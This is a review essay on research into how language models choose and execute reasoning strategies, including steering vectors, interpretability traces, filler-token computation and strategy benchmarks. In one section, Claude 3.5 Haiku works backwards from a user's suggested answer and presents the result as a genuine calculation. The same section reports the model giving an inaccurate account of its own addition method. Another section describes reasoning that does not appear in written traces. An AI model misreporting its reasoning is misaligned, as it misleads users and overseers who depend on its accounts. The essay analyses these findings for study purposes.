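A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers train it further to make a reasoning model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid in which the base model writes all the text and the reasoning model only determines when each kind of reasoning step should happen. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to carry out those steps.

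To identify the moves, the researchers had the reasoning models answer about 12,000 exam questions from many subjects, which produced some 430,000 sentences of reasoning. They sorted these sentences with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each sentence's activations from a few of them, here at most three. The dictionaries they chose had only 5 to 15 directions, so each direction had to stand for a broad kind of sentence. A language model read examples of each kind and gave it a name, such as "Applying Known Formulas". When a person named one model's 15 categories without seeing these labels, 8 of the names matched exactly and 6 partly. Most categories are single moves, while a strategy such as working backwards would combine several.

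The second step was to find a vector in the base model for each category. The researchers ran the base model on text that the reasoning model had written and noted every position where the two models predicted different next tokens. The autoencoder assigned each of these positions to a category. The researchers then adjusted that category's vector until adding it made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to add the vector, and left the base model's weights unchanged.

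At each step of the hybrid, both models process the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid outputs that token. Otherwise, the program uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a category and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model then generates the token.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

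gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

The base model Qwen2.5-32B got 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A reasoning model trained from it got 97.2%, and a hybrid of the two got 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered 26.0 of the 27.7 points between them, or about 94%. The researchers tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, four with distillation, and one, QwQ, with imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

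| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement | 83% | 95% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement | 71% | 83% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement | 88% | 50% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement | 94% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | 12–16% |
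| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ 32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 23–29% |

When a third test, also of competition problems, is included, the reinforcement-learning pairs recovered 76% of the gap on average. The distilled pairs recovered about 8%, or 11% if QwQ is counted as distilled. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use moves its base model already has, while distillation also changes the moves themselves.

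The 76% figure averages quite different results. The smallest reasoning model beat its base model by only 9 points on MATH500, so there was little to recover. For the 7B and 32B models on the two harder tests, where the gaps were 22 to 35 points, the hybrid recovered 49% to 60% of the gap. That is still a lot for a base model with unchanged weights, but on harder problems this method missed nearly half of what training had added.

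The researchers argue that the vectors can't simply be feeding answers to the base model, because a dozen or so vectors applied to 5–12% of the tokens carry too little information. Picking one of 15 categories conveys less than four bits, although the choice of position and the strength of steering add more. Their control experiments support this argument. With the full method, the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement-learning pairs both recovered about 77% of the gap, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, so it matters which move the hybrid makes. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones made both hybrids worse than their base models. Steering at random positions also made the smaller hybrid worse than its base model, while the larger one recovered 28% of the gap.

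The small share of steered tokens understates how much the steering matters, though. The hybrid steers only where the two models disagree, and those tokens are the most likely to decide whether the solution is correct. Finding them also requires running the full reasoning model alongside the base model. "When" therefore covers a good deal here, including knowledge of where this particular base model is about to go wrong.

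The result for distilled models is harder to interpret, because distillation may have installed new moves or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their procedure may have missed vectors for moves the base model already had. Recovery rose with the size of the base model, which they take to mean that larger base models already have more of the moves that distillation teaches.

### A signal that does nothing in the base model

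In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in one of the distilled pairs, the 8B model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave both models text that the reasoning model had written and computed a backtracking vector from each. To capture what leads up to backtracking, they used activations from 8 to 13 tokens before it began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

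The two vectors pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either to the base model had no such effect. The vector computed from the base model did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the reasoning model has learned to respond to by backtracking.

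This complicates the idea that base models can already reason and only need to learn when to do so. The signal Ward and colleagues found in the base model looks more like part of a trigger than part of a method. It was there before the reasoning training, but nothing in the base model turned it into backtracking. Training seems to have connected the two. This would help explain why the hybrid built from the same pair recovered essentially none of the gap, since adding a vector cannot trigger a mechanism that isn't connected to it.

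Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models. The direction was active across much of the reasoning model's text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

### How general the timing is

The hybrid was tested only on mathematics. Its categories also lean towards mathematics, although they were derived from questions in many subjects. The results can't show whether the same timing would work for a legal question or a riddle.

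At least one part of the timing seems to be shared between subjects. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied the moment when a reasoning model has proposed an answer and can either stop or carry on. At each proposed answer, they had the model complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9. For each of three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions on science and general knowledge, they subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a confidence vector. Within each of the three 32B models they studied, the five vectors were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

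The confidence vector also affected whether the model carried on after proposing an answer. In Qwen 3 32B, subtracting the vector just after a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 points. A vector computed on one set of problems generally worked on the others. When the vector was added from a proposed answer onwards, the three models on average proposed about four fewer further answers and used about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

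This is evidence of a link between what Nelson and Narens call monitoring and control, because a direction derived from the model's assessment of its own answer changes what the model does next. The link looks weaker when nobody intervenes. Across all proposed answers, stated confidence correlated only 0.15 with whether the model stopped there (the maximum possible with this data was about 0.6). The vector also mostly controls how the model allocates effort. In about 87% of these chains of thought, the model never proposed a second, different answer, so most of the "backtracking" was rechecking. The problems covered several subjects, but they were all exam-style questions with a single correct answer.

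Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, report six internal "metacognitive" states that shape a model's reasoning, including its assessment of its own ability and the effort it puts in. To find the model's assessment of its ability, they opened the same question by telling the model either that it was a mathematical expert or that it was a small model that often makes mistakes. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to detect which opening the model had received. In the two largest Qwen models, the probes for all six states were almost perfect.

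Li and colleagues also tested the probes on factual trivia questions, unlike those in their training. Accuracy ranged from 54% in Llama 4 Scout to 94% in one Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. They argue that this transfer rules out task-specific shortcuts. But the trivia questions came with the same kinds of opening as the training questions, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the wording would also transfer. In one model, the probe for effort was already perfect after the first layer, which fits this simpler explanation.

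Steering provides limited causal evidence. On a 16-question test, the 14B Qwen model got 4 answers right when Li and colleagues suppressed the "capability" direction, 6 without steering, and 7 when they enhanced it. In the 30B model, enhancing the same direction reduced the score from 14 to 13. Steering the "effort" direction in that model had a clearer effect, shortening answers from an average of 686 words to 491 while the score went from 13 to 14. Length seems easier to steer than the quality of reasoning in these tests, none of which checked whether the model changed its strategy.

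### Two routes to one sum

A model can also run several procedures at once, even on a problem as small as 36 + 59. Researchers who traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using what is in effect a memorised addition table for single digits. Since 6 and 9 add to 15, the answer must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

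The model needs both paths, one for the last digit and one for the rest, so it doesn't choose between the two strategies. Unlike Lieder and Griffiths's reasoner, a network can run both and combine the results.

The last-digit path also operates in places that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In an academic citation, it helped add the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959, the year its numbering counts from, to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" inside the model, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same mechanism in many kinds of text, which a list of its training topics wouldn't reveal. Researchers still don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

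In Claude 3.5 Haiku, two groups of features affect whether the model answers a question or declines. Features that promote declining are active by default when a user asks something, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it can't find a record of "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named a sport anyway.

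This trigger can misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His familiar name weakened the model's tendency to decline, even though the model lacked the answer. A familiar name works as a surface cue because the model usually has some information about the person.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

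After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign of it in the computation they had traced.

The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its predictions more accurate. Training did not require the explanation to match the method, so a mismatch need not mean that the model was hiding anything. A correct description of the schoolbook method shows that the model can describe that method, and perhaps that it could carry it out if told to, but it is little evidence of how the model produced its answer.

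An explanation given after an answer is easy to doubt because it can't have affected the answer, but later tokens can draw on steps that a model writes before answering. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem, the trace showed that it used the root of 64, as its written steps implied. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate internally, and the researchers added a user's suggestion for the final answer. But here the model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate value that would lead to that answer, and presented this value as the result of a calculation.

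Changing the suggested answer distinguished the two cases. In the cosine problem, the written steps changed to reach the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model still gave 8 as the root of 64. Any account of a strategy can be tested the same way, by changing something that should matter only if the account is true, or only if it is false, and checking whether the answer changes. Without such a test, an explanation such as "I worked backwards" is a hypothesis about the model's method.

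### Working without writing

If written steps can misdescribe a method, a model might also choose a method without writing anything. One way to test this is to put meaningless text, known as filler tokens, between the question and the model's answer. The model can't write down its reasoning, but each filler token gives it another position at which to compute. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common benchmarks with filler tokens than without them.

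Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that newer models do benefit from both additions to the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted after the problem. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect, and both gains were far too large to be chance. On generated arithmetic problems, ten repeats raised accuracy from 46% to 60%. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

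Greenblatt described this as a case of "(very basic) meta-cognition" without a chain of thought. A reader of the post asked why, and suggested that models learn, when reasoning in writing, to look at what they have already tried and try something else. This habit might carry over weakly to their activations, and the extra tokens would then give the model a few more attempts at the problem. Greenblatt replied that by "meta-cognition" he meant "somewhat flexibly deciding what to think about", conceded that another word would have been better, and agreed that the explanation could be something less interesting.

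The concession seems right, because extra accuracy shows only that the model used the extra positions for something. It doesn't show that the model assessed its progress or decided what to work on. The gain could even come entirely from better arithmetic, as the original post acknowledged. (Oddly, the reader's alternative is nearer to strategy selection than the original claim, since it has the model trying one approach and then another.)

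Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) later studied what happens at the filler positions in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked two large open models for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. At each layer and position, they converted the activations into the token the model would have predicted from them. The first number tended to appear at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

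The model relies on this hidden work. In a simpler task with one fact and one given number, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored activations at the filler positions with those from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from around 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

For a task with several equations, they also compared filler with written reasoning. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values formed in the same order across the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. The model seems to use its ordinary way of answering with more positions available, and there is no sign of the second attempt that the reader of Greenblatt's post imagined.

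Filler can also change what the model is doing. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a Qwen model that multiplied four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy. Fibonacci numbers used as filler raised this by 1.5 points, but the names of animals, fruits or colours dropped it to nearly zero. These filler words probably triggered some other behaviour. A lack of computation can't explain the drop, because the words also gave the model extra positions to compute in.

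Brauer and colleagues' method could show whether a model ever selects a strategy in this silent way, if it were applied to problems that allow more than one. In Luchins's puzzle with jars of 23, 49 and 3, only the long formula calculates 49 − 23 = 26 as an intermediate step. If 26 appeared at the filler positions, that would suggest the model was using the long formula, whatever explanation it produced afterwards. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, only the short formula works, so 76 − 28 = 48 should not appear at those positions if the model is choosing between the formulas.

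## Which approaches models choose on ordinary problems, and whether they fit

Most people who bring a problem to a language model want help with a sum, a puzzle or a decision, and aren't trying to trick it. Researchers also test models on harder problems whose form is misleading, as in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026). On ordinary problems, a model can choose a poor method without anyone noticing, because the method often still reaches the answer.

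Researchers can measure a model's choice of strategy by classifying the strategy in its trace (the reasoning it wrote), telling it to use each strategy in turn, and comparing its free choice with the best strategy for each problem. The first step shows only which strategies the model tends to use, so the other two are needed to find out whether another strategy would have worked better.

### Bad choices and bad execution

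A wrong answer can come from a poor strategy or from a good one badly carried out. *StrategyBench* (2026), a test of how well models formulate strategies, lists this ambiguity among its own limitations. A little algebra shows why it matters. Suppose a model picks a fitting strategy with probability q. Let a be its accuracy with a fitting strategy and b its accuracy with an unfitting one. Then

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

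If q is 0.95, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the model gets 86% of problems right. This score can fall by nearly the same amount for two quite different reasons:

| | q | a | b | Accuracy | Accuracy when told the right strategy | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Chooses worse | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Executes worse | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

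The last two models have similar accuracy for different reasons. Telling each model which strategy to use sets q to 1. This raises the accuracy of the model that chooses badly to 90%, but barely improves the one that executes badly. The selection gap is the difference between the two accuracy columns and equals (1 − q) × (a − b), so choosing badly has little effect on accuracy if the strategies are about equally good.

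*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split to any number of strategies, multiplying the chance of choosing each one by the accuracy it gives and adding the results. An ordinary language model's responses are a mixture of strategies, with no separate variable that records which one is in use (*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, 2026). Researchers therefore have to estimate the chance of choosing a strategy, q, from traces, and its accuracy, a, by instructing the model to use it.

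Both estimates can be wrong. If a model chooses well mainly on problems it finds easy, its accuracy after a good choice overstates how accurate it would be using that strategy on every problem. The model may also ignore the instruction, or follow it and do worse because it has more to attend to.

### What models do by default

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, took all three steps with logic puzzles. In one example, each of three people, A, B and C, either always tells the truth or always lies. A says that if C is truthful, then B is a liar. B says that A is truthful if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is truthful.

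One way to solve this puzzle is to suppose something and look for a contradiction. If A were a liar, C's statement would be false, so C would be a liar too. But A's statement only concerns the case where C is truthful, so it would be true, and a liar can't have made it. A is therefore truthful, and the rest follows. Another way is to build a chain of deductions without supposing anything. C's statement means that A and C are the same type, so B, who in effect says they differ, is lying. That makes A's statement true, so A and C are both truthful. Zhang and colleagues call these strategies supposition following and chain construction. They also describe a compound strategy, which combines several relationships through intermediate conclusions, and a concatenation strategy, which merges statements into one.

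They gave two models prompts that described a strategy and its steps, and labelled 100 responses to each prompt by hand. They did the same for a prompt that named no strategy:

| Share of responses using the strategy | Phi-4, told to | Phi-4, not told | R1-Distill 7B, told to | R1-Distill 7B, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition | 99% | 88% | 81% | 64% |
| Chain | 61% | 12% | 53% | 11% |
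| Compound | 81% | 12% | 78% | 34% |
| Concatenation | 55% | 17% | 32% | 2% |

Both models usually use supposition when the prompt doesn't specify a strategy, and both can use other strategies when told to, though far from reliably. The default varies between models. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Mondorf and Plank in which Zephyr 7B used supposition in 60% of cases, while Llama 2 70B preferred chains. The strategy labels are loose, though. A response counts as compound if it reaches intermediate conclusions before the final one, as most reasoning longer than a line does, and some responses to the neutral prompt got more than one label.

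A model can have a favourite strategy and still switch when the problem calls for it. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) showed models a set of on/off variables over several trials and asked which two determined the outcome, given the rule that connected them. A solver can test each pair against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and cross off the pairs that each trial rules out. With three variables there are only 3 pairs, and the models mostly tested each pair. With 16 variables there are 120, and the models mostly crossed pairs off, except when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" (XOR) or its opposite. On those rules DeepSeek's models switched less, and Qwen's hardly at all.

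Hu and colleagues consider this rational because, on their account, XOR trials rule out too little to make crossing off worth the effort. The arithmetic doesn't clearly support that. Suppose 8 of the 16 variables are on in a trial. If the rule is "both are on", 28 pairs survive a positive outcome and 92 survive a negative one. Under XOR, 64 pairs survive a positive outcome and 56 survive a negative one. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, an average of about 60 pairs survive the XOR trial, against 77 for "both are on". "Both are on" is probably easier because a positive outcome eliminates eight whole variables, which simplifies the bookkeeping, while an XOR outcome eliminates none. The models' choice may still be sensible, but Hu and colleagues never told a model to use the other strategy, so their claim that the choice fits the problem is untested. DeepSeek's reasoning model was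 also nearly perfect on every rule, so a better choice could help it mainly by shortening its work.

The switch is good evidence that the problem affects the choice of procedure. As in Lieder and Griffiths's sorting task, the relevant features (the number of variables and the rule) are visible at a glance. But they leave much of the choice unexplained. In a statistical model of the choices, the number of pairs and trials accounted for only a modest share of the variation.

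### Free choice against a fixed strategy

Zhang and colleagues then measured accuracy on 2,400 truth-teller puzzles from TruthQuest and 1,000 puzzles from ZebraLogic, in which clues determine who lives in which house and with which pet. The third row of this table is an average calculated from their figures.

| | Phi-4, TruthQuest | R1-Distill 7B, TruthQuest | Phi-4, ZebraLogic | Qwen3 8B, ZebraLogic |
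|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 47.2% | 63.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Best single forced strategy | 49.0% | 63.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Average of the four forced strategies | 47.2% | 62.4% | 26.0% | 31.6% |
| At least one of the four is right | 82.9% | 90.1% | 37.7% | 36.4% |

Free choice does about as well as picking one of the four strategies at random. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't select the best strategy without further information. The bottom row, which they call an oracle, shows the score if the model always knew which of the four responses to trust. For Phi-4 on TruthQuest, the oracle score is 34 points above the best single strategy and nearly 36 above free choice.

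That would be a very large selection gap, but much of it may be luck. The models generated their responses with some randomness, so the same prompt can give a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. If four strategies each had an independent 47% chance of success on every puzzle, at least one would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.53⁴), which is higher than the oracle's 82.9%. Real tries aren't independent, since some puzzles are hard whatever the method, but the example shows that the oracle score can be high even if the strategies are equally good on every puzzle. A fair comparison would give one strategy four tries and count any success. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their oracle score sets only an upper limit on the gap.

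There is some evidence of real differences between strategies on ZebraLogic. Telling Phi-4 to build a chain gave its best score on the easy puzzles (65.3%) but its worst on the hard ones (9.4%, against 12.7% for the compound strategy). Easy puzzles make up 28% of the set, so using chains on those and the compound strategy on the hard ones would score 0.28 × 65.3 + 0.72 × 12.7 = 27.4% overall, 0.4 points better than using the compound strategy throughout. The pattern was reversed with Qwen3, where chains were the best forced strategy on hard puzzles, though by a margin small enough to be chance.

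Phi-4 also did better on hard puzzles with no instructions (15.1%) than when told to use any of the four strategies. Either its own choice of strategy helped, or the instructions hurt its performance. These are all small open models, far behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would score.

### Is there a best style for each kind of problem?

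A rule for matching strategies to kinds of problem would be more useful if it held for many models. Guo and colleagues looked for such a rule with StyleBench, which tests five styles of reasoning on 15 open models, from 270 million to 120 billion parameters. In chain of thought, the model writes out every step in full. Chain of draft shortens each step to a brief note, and sketch of thought compresses the argument into symbols. The other two styles imitate a search. Tree of thought prompts the model to play three experts who compare their reasoning, and algorithm of thought prompts it to work forwards and then check backwards from the answer.

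Some pairings of strategy and task held across model sizes. Plain chain of thought had the highest average accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, for small, medium and large models alike. Sketches did best by a wide margin on LogiQA, a set of logical reading questions. The two search styles helped only large models, mainly on competition mathematics and the game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

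Averages over a group hide how much the choice matters to any one model. Guo and colleagues give full results for a 7B Qwen model:

| Style | Competition maths (AIME) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Game of 24 | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.4% | 76.4% | 92.4% | 17.6% | 40.0% | 50.2% |
| Chain of draft | 25.6% | 81.2% | 92.8% | 22.8% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| Sketch of thought | 23.4% | 73.0% | 89.8% | 24.4% | 51.8% | 52.5% |
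| Tree of thought | 23.2% | 75.2% | 91.6% | 16.4% | 32.8% | 47.8% |
| Algorithm of thought | 23.4% | 79.8% | 92.0% | 15.4% | 29.4% | 48.0% |

On GSM8K, all five styles score within three points of each other, and chain of thought comes second. Picking the best style for each of the five tasks gives this model an average of 55.2%, only about one point more than using chain of draft for everything. Guo and colleagues also trained selectors for this model, one of which beat every fixed style. Any gain much larger than one point would have to come from telling apart problems within a task, and those differences are the hardest to separate from luck.

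One competition problem, tried on five models, asks how many divisors of n², where n = 2³¹ × 3¹⁹, are smaller than n but don't divide n. There are 1,228 divisors of n² below n, and 639 of them divide n, so the answer is 589. Ten of the 25 responses were right. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, got it only with tree of thought, the 7B model only with chain of thought and chain of draft, and the 32B model not at all. An oracle would record tree of thought as the right strategy for the 3B model based on a single response. Another ten responses, including all five from the 32B model, gave 588, which is what a sound method would produce if it mistakenly counted n among the divisors smaller than itself. In terms of the split, these look like failures of a, and a better choice of style wouldn't obviously have prevented them.

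In StyleBench, Guo and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens on three of the tasks and 2,048 on the other two, which penalises styles that ask for long answers. In a case study on one game-of-24 puzzle, 15 of 25 responses never reached a final answer. Five more were credited for saying there was no solution, although another model had solved the puzzle with (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2. They also report that medium-sized models averaged at best about 6% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options would give 20%. The 7B Qwen model belongs to that group, and its scores of 73% to 81% don't fit that average unless the set-up differed. The pairings are suggestive, but only the large differences, such as those on LogiQA, deserve much weight, and even there the token cap may have helped the shorter styles.

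### Best for whom?

In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and model solutions to 4,895 difficult mathematics problems, using a list of 30 strategies. People more often drew extra lines, looked for symmetry or found a quantity that stays constant, while models more often set up coordinates and did algebra. The difference was much smaller in algebra and number theory and largest in geometry, where a mathematician might well think the model had chosen badly.

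Liang and colleagues tested whether the strategies would help by giving them one at a time, as hints, to two small reasoning models. How often solvers used a strategy poorly predicted how well it worked as a hint. Hints about setting up coordinates tended to work better when they came from a model's solution, while hints about similar triangles tended to work better when they came from a person's.

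Lieder and Griffiths's formula uses the solver's own expected payoff, so the best strategy depends on who is solving the problem. A person who spots a symmetry in a geometry problem may finish in two lines, but a model that is careless with geometric constructions and reliable at algebra could be right to work through the coordinates. The model's choice isn't unfit just because an expert would have chosen differently.

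There is still some sign of a selection gap in geometry. On Liang and colleagues' problems, hints from human solutions raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 63.8% to 66.0%, and hints from model solutions raised it to 65.4%. The human hints helped a 14B model most in geometry and combinatorics, so that model could at least sometimes carry out approaches it wouldn't have picked on its own.

### Naming the skill a problem needs

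To choose a strategy deliberately, a solver needs what Flavell called knowledge about strategies. *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) made an early case that language models have it. The researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to label the skill required by each training question in two mathematics datasets. GPT-4 then grouped these labels into broader families, which made sense to human readers.

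In the test of the labels, a model saw the full list of skills and picked the one it needed to solve a new question. It then received solved examples drawn at random from the training questions with that label. This improved the accuracy of several strong models, including some that wrote code to help with the calculation.

The result shows that a model can sort problems in a way that helps solve them, but not that it uses this knowledge without being prompted. In the experiment, the model is prompted to name the skill and a program fetches the examples, so the model doesn't decide when to use the labels. A model can also know about a method without using it, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly describes schoolbook addition but adds numbers differently. A skill label is broader than a strategy, since two problems about triangles can share a label and need different approaches. And any method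 of finding relevant examples would probably produce some of the gain, whether or not the label reflects how the model reasons.

### A census of reasoning

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) has a much broader scope than the experiments so far, which use a few strategies on a few kinds of problem. It lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from research on human thinking. Some are properties, such as logical coherence, and some are ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause and effect. Others are operations, such as working backwards or verifying a step, and five are metacognitive controls, including strategy selection. GPT-4.1 read each trace and scored every element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

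Li and colleagues studied 192,212 traces. Sixteen text models produced 169,552 of them by solving the same 10,597 problems, and an audio model produced 4,660. The other 18,000 come from an existing set of solutions to image problems, which they count as their eighteenth model. For comparison with people, they wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise and collected 1,346 recordings from 236 volunteers who thought aloud while solving them. Fifteen of the text models solved the same 30 problems once each.

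The problems range from well-structured to ill-structured. An arithmetic word problem has a clear goal and a known method for reaching it. Working out why a friend is slow to answer texts, and what to do about it, is in the middle. Case analyses, design tasks and dilemmas have unclear goals and several defensible answers.

The 28 elements ranked in nearly the same order of frequency for every model (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be exactly the same order). Logical coherence, step-by-step sequence and reasoning forward from the facts were near the top. The similarity may be partly because seven of the 16 text models are DeepSeek-R1 or distilled from it. The models differed mostly in how much of each element they wrote overall.

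Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces on the 30 shared problems. After adjustment for trace length, models scored higher than people on strategy selection, at 0.84 against 0.66 on the two-point scale. The score measures whether a trace discusses or explores approaches, not whether the approach was a good one, so it doesn't show that models are better at choosing strategies. Traces with wrong answers scored nearly as high as those with right ones (0.75 against 0.86 for models, and 0.65 against 0.69 for people). People solving problems aloud also leave out steps they have practised, so the recordings would miss some of their choices.

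What changed with the kind of problem is more revealing. Li and colleagues estimated how each score moved between the story problems and the case analyses:

| Change from story problems to case analyses | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying individual steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Judging overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Managing goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge and ability | +0.12 | −0.16 |
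| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |

The models checked their work much less, and talked more about approaches, on problems whose answers can't be checked by recalculating. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to verify from training that rewarded checkable answers, which would explain why they do it less when there is nothing to recompute. Part of the contrast with people comes from the scale, because people's average score for verification started at only 0.41 and could hardly have dropped by 0.76. The scale can't explain the results for goals and self-assessment, where people and models moved in opposite directions.

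Models write fewer signs of monitoring, in Nelson and Narens's sense, on problems where a solver can't rely on a fixed procedure. They might still be monitoring without writing it down, but someone reading the trace would have less evidence to judge by, especially as the models' wrong answers were almost as logically coherent as their right ones. People's answers were much less coherent when they were wrong.

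### Telling models how to proceed

Li and colleagues also looked at the order of the elements. On algorithmic problems and on diagnosis problems like the one about the friend, models most often began by reasoning forward from the facts, but the sequence most associated with success began by picking out the relevant features. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't hold for the story problems in the shared set, where successful traces from both people and models began by reasoning forward.

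Li and colleagues tested whether instructing models to follow the successful order would help. For each type of problem, they extracted a sequence of seven elements associated with success and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions. The 1,215-word instructions for dilemmas told the model to isolate the conflicting values, then generate and organise options, and finally examine the decisive details. Fifteen text models each tried 50 problems of 11 types, with and without the instructions.

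| Change in accuracy, in points | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest models | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Five weakest models | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

The strongest models seem to have a selection gap like the one in the second row of the first table. They do better when told how to proceed, so they must already have been able to carry out the steps. The weakest models lost accuracy overall, and Li and colleagues think that following a long plan while solving the problem was too much for them. That would be a failure of execution, though individual models varied a great deal. One of the weakest, an 8B Hermes model, gained 21 points on ill-structured problems and lost 23 on well-structured ones.

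The average gain of 9.7 points on ill-structured problems depends heavily on the dilemmas. The strongest models gained 8.4 points on case analyses and 2.0 on design tasks, so without the dilemmas the average would be 5.2, slightly less than for well-structured problems. The comparison is also between detailed instructions and none, so it can't show that the order of the steps matters, or that it suits one type of problem in particular. Evidence for that would be models doing worse with the same steps shuffled, or with the instructions for another type. Twelve hundred words about competing values and affected parties might improve an answer to a dilemma whatever order the steps were in.

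### When a model does the marking

The grading method matters most for the dilemmas. GPT-4.1 graded each answer by comparing it with a reference. For problems without a checkable answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference, and an answer counted as correct if GPT-4.1 judged it at least as good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the instructions, so they may have helped by making answers resemble Claude's. The largest gain came on the dilemmas, where that resemblance would make an answer more likely to be marked correct.

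The scores on the full collection show how much this standard varies between types of problem. Qwen3 32B was "correct" on 94.5% of dilemmas and only 78.2% of algorithmic problems, but this doesn't mean that dilemmas are easier to resolve than quadratic equations. The grading may also disadvantage people, because their spoken answers to a case analysis had to match a polished written one. GPT-4.1 marked 507 of the 1,346 human answers correct.

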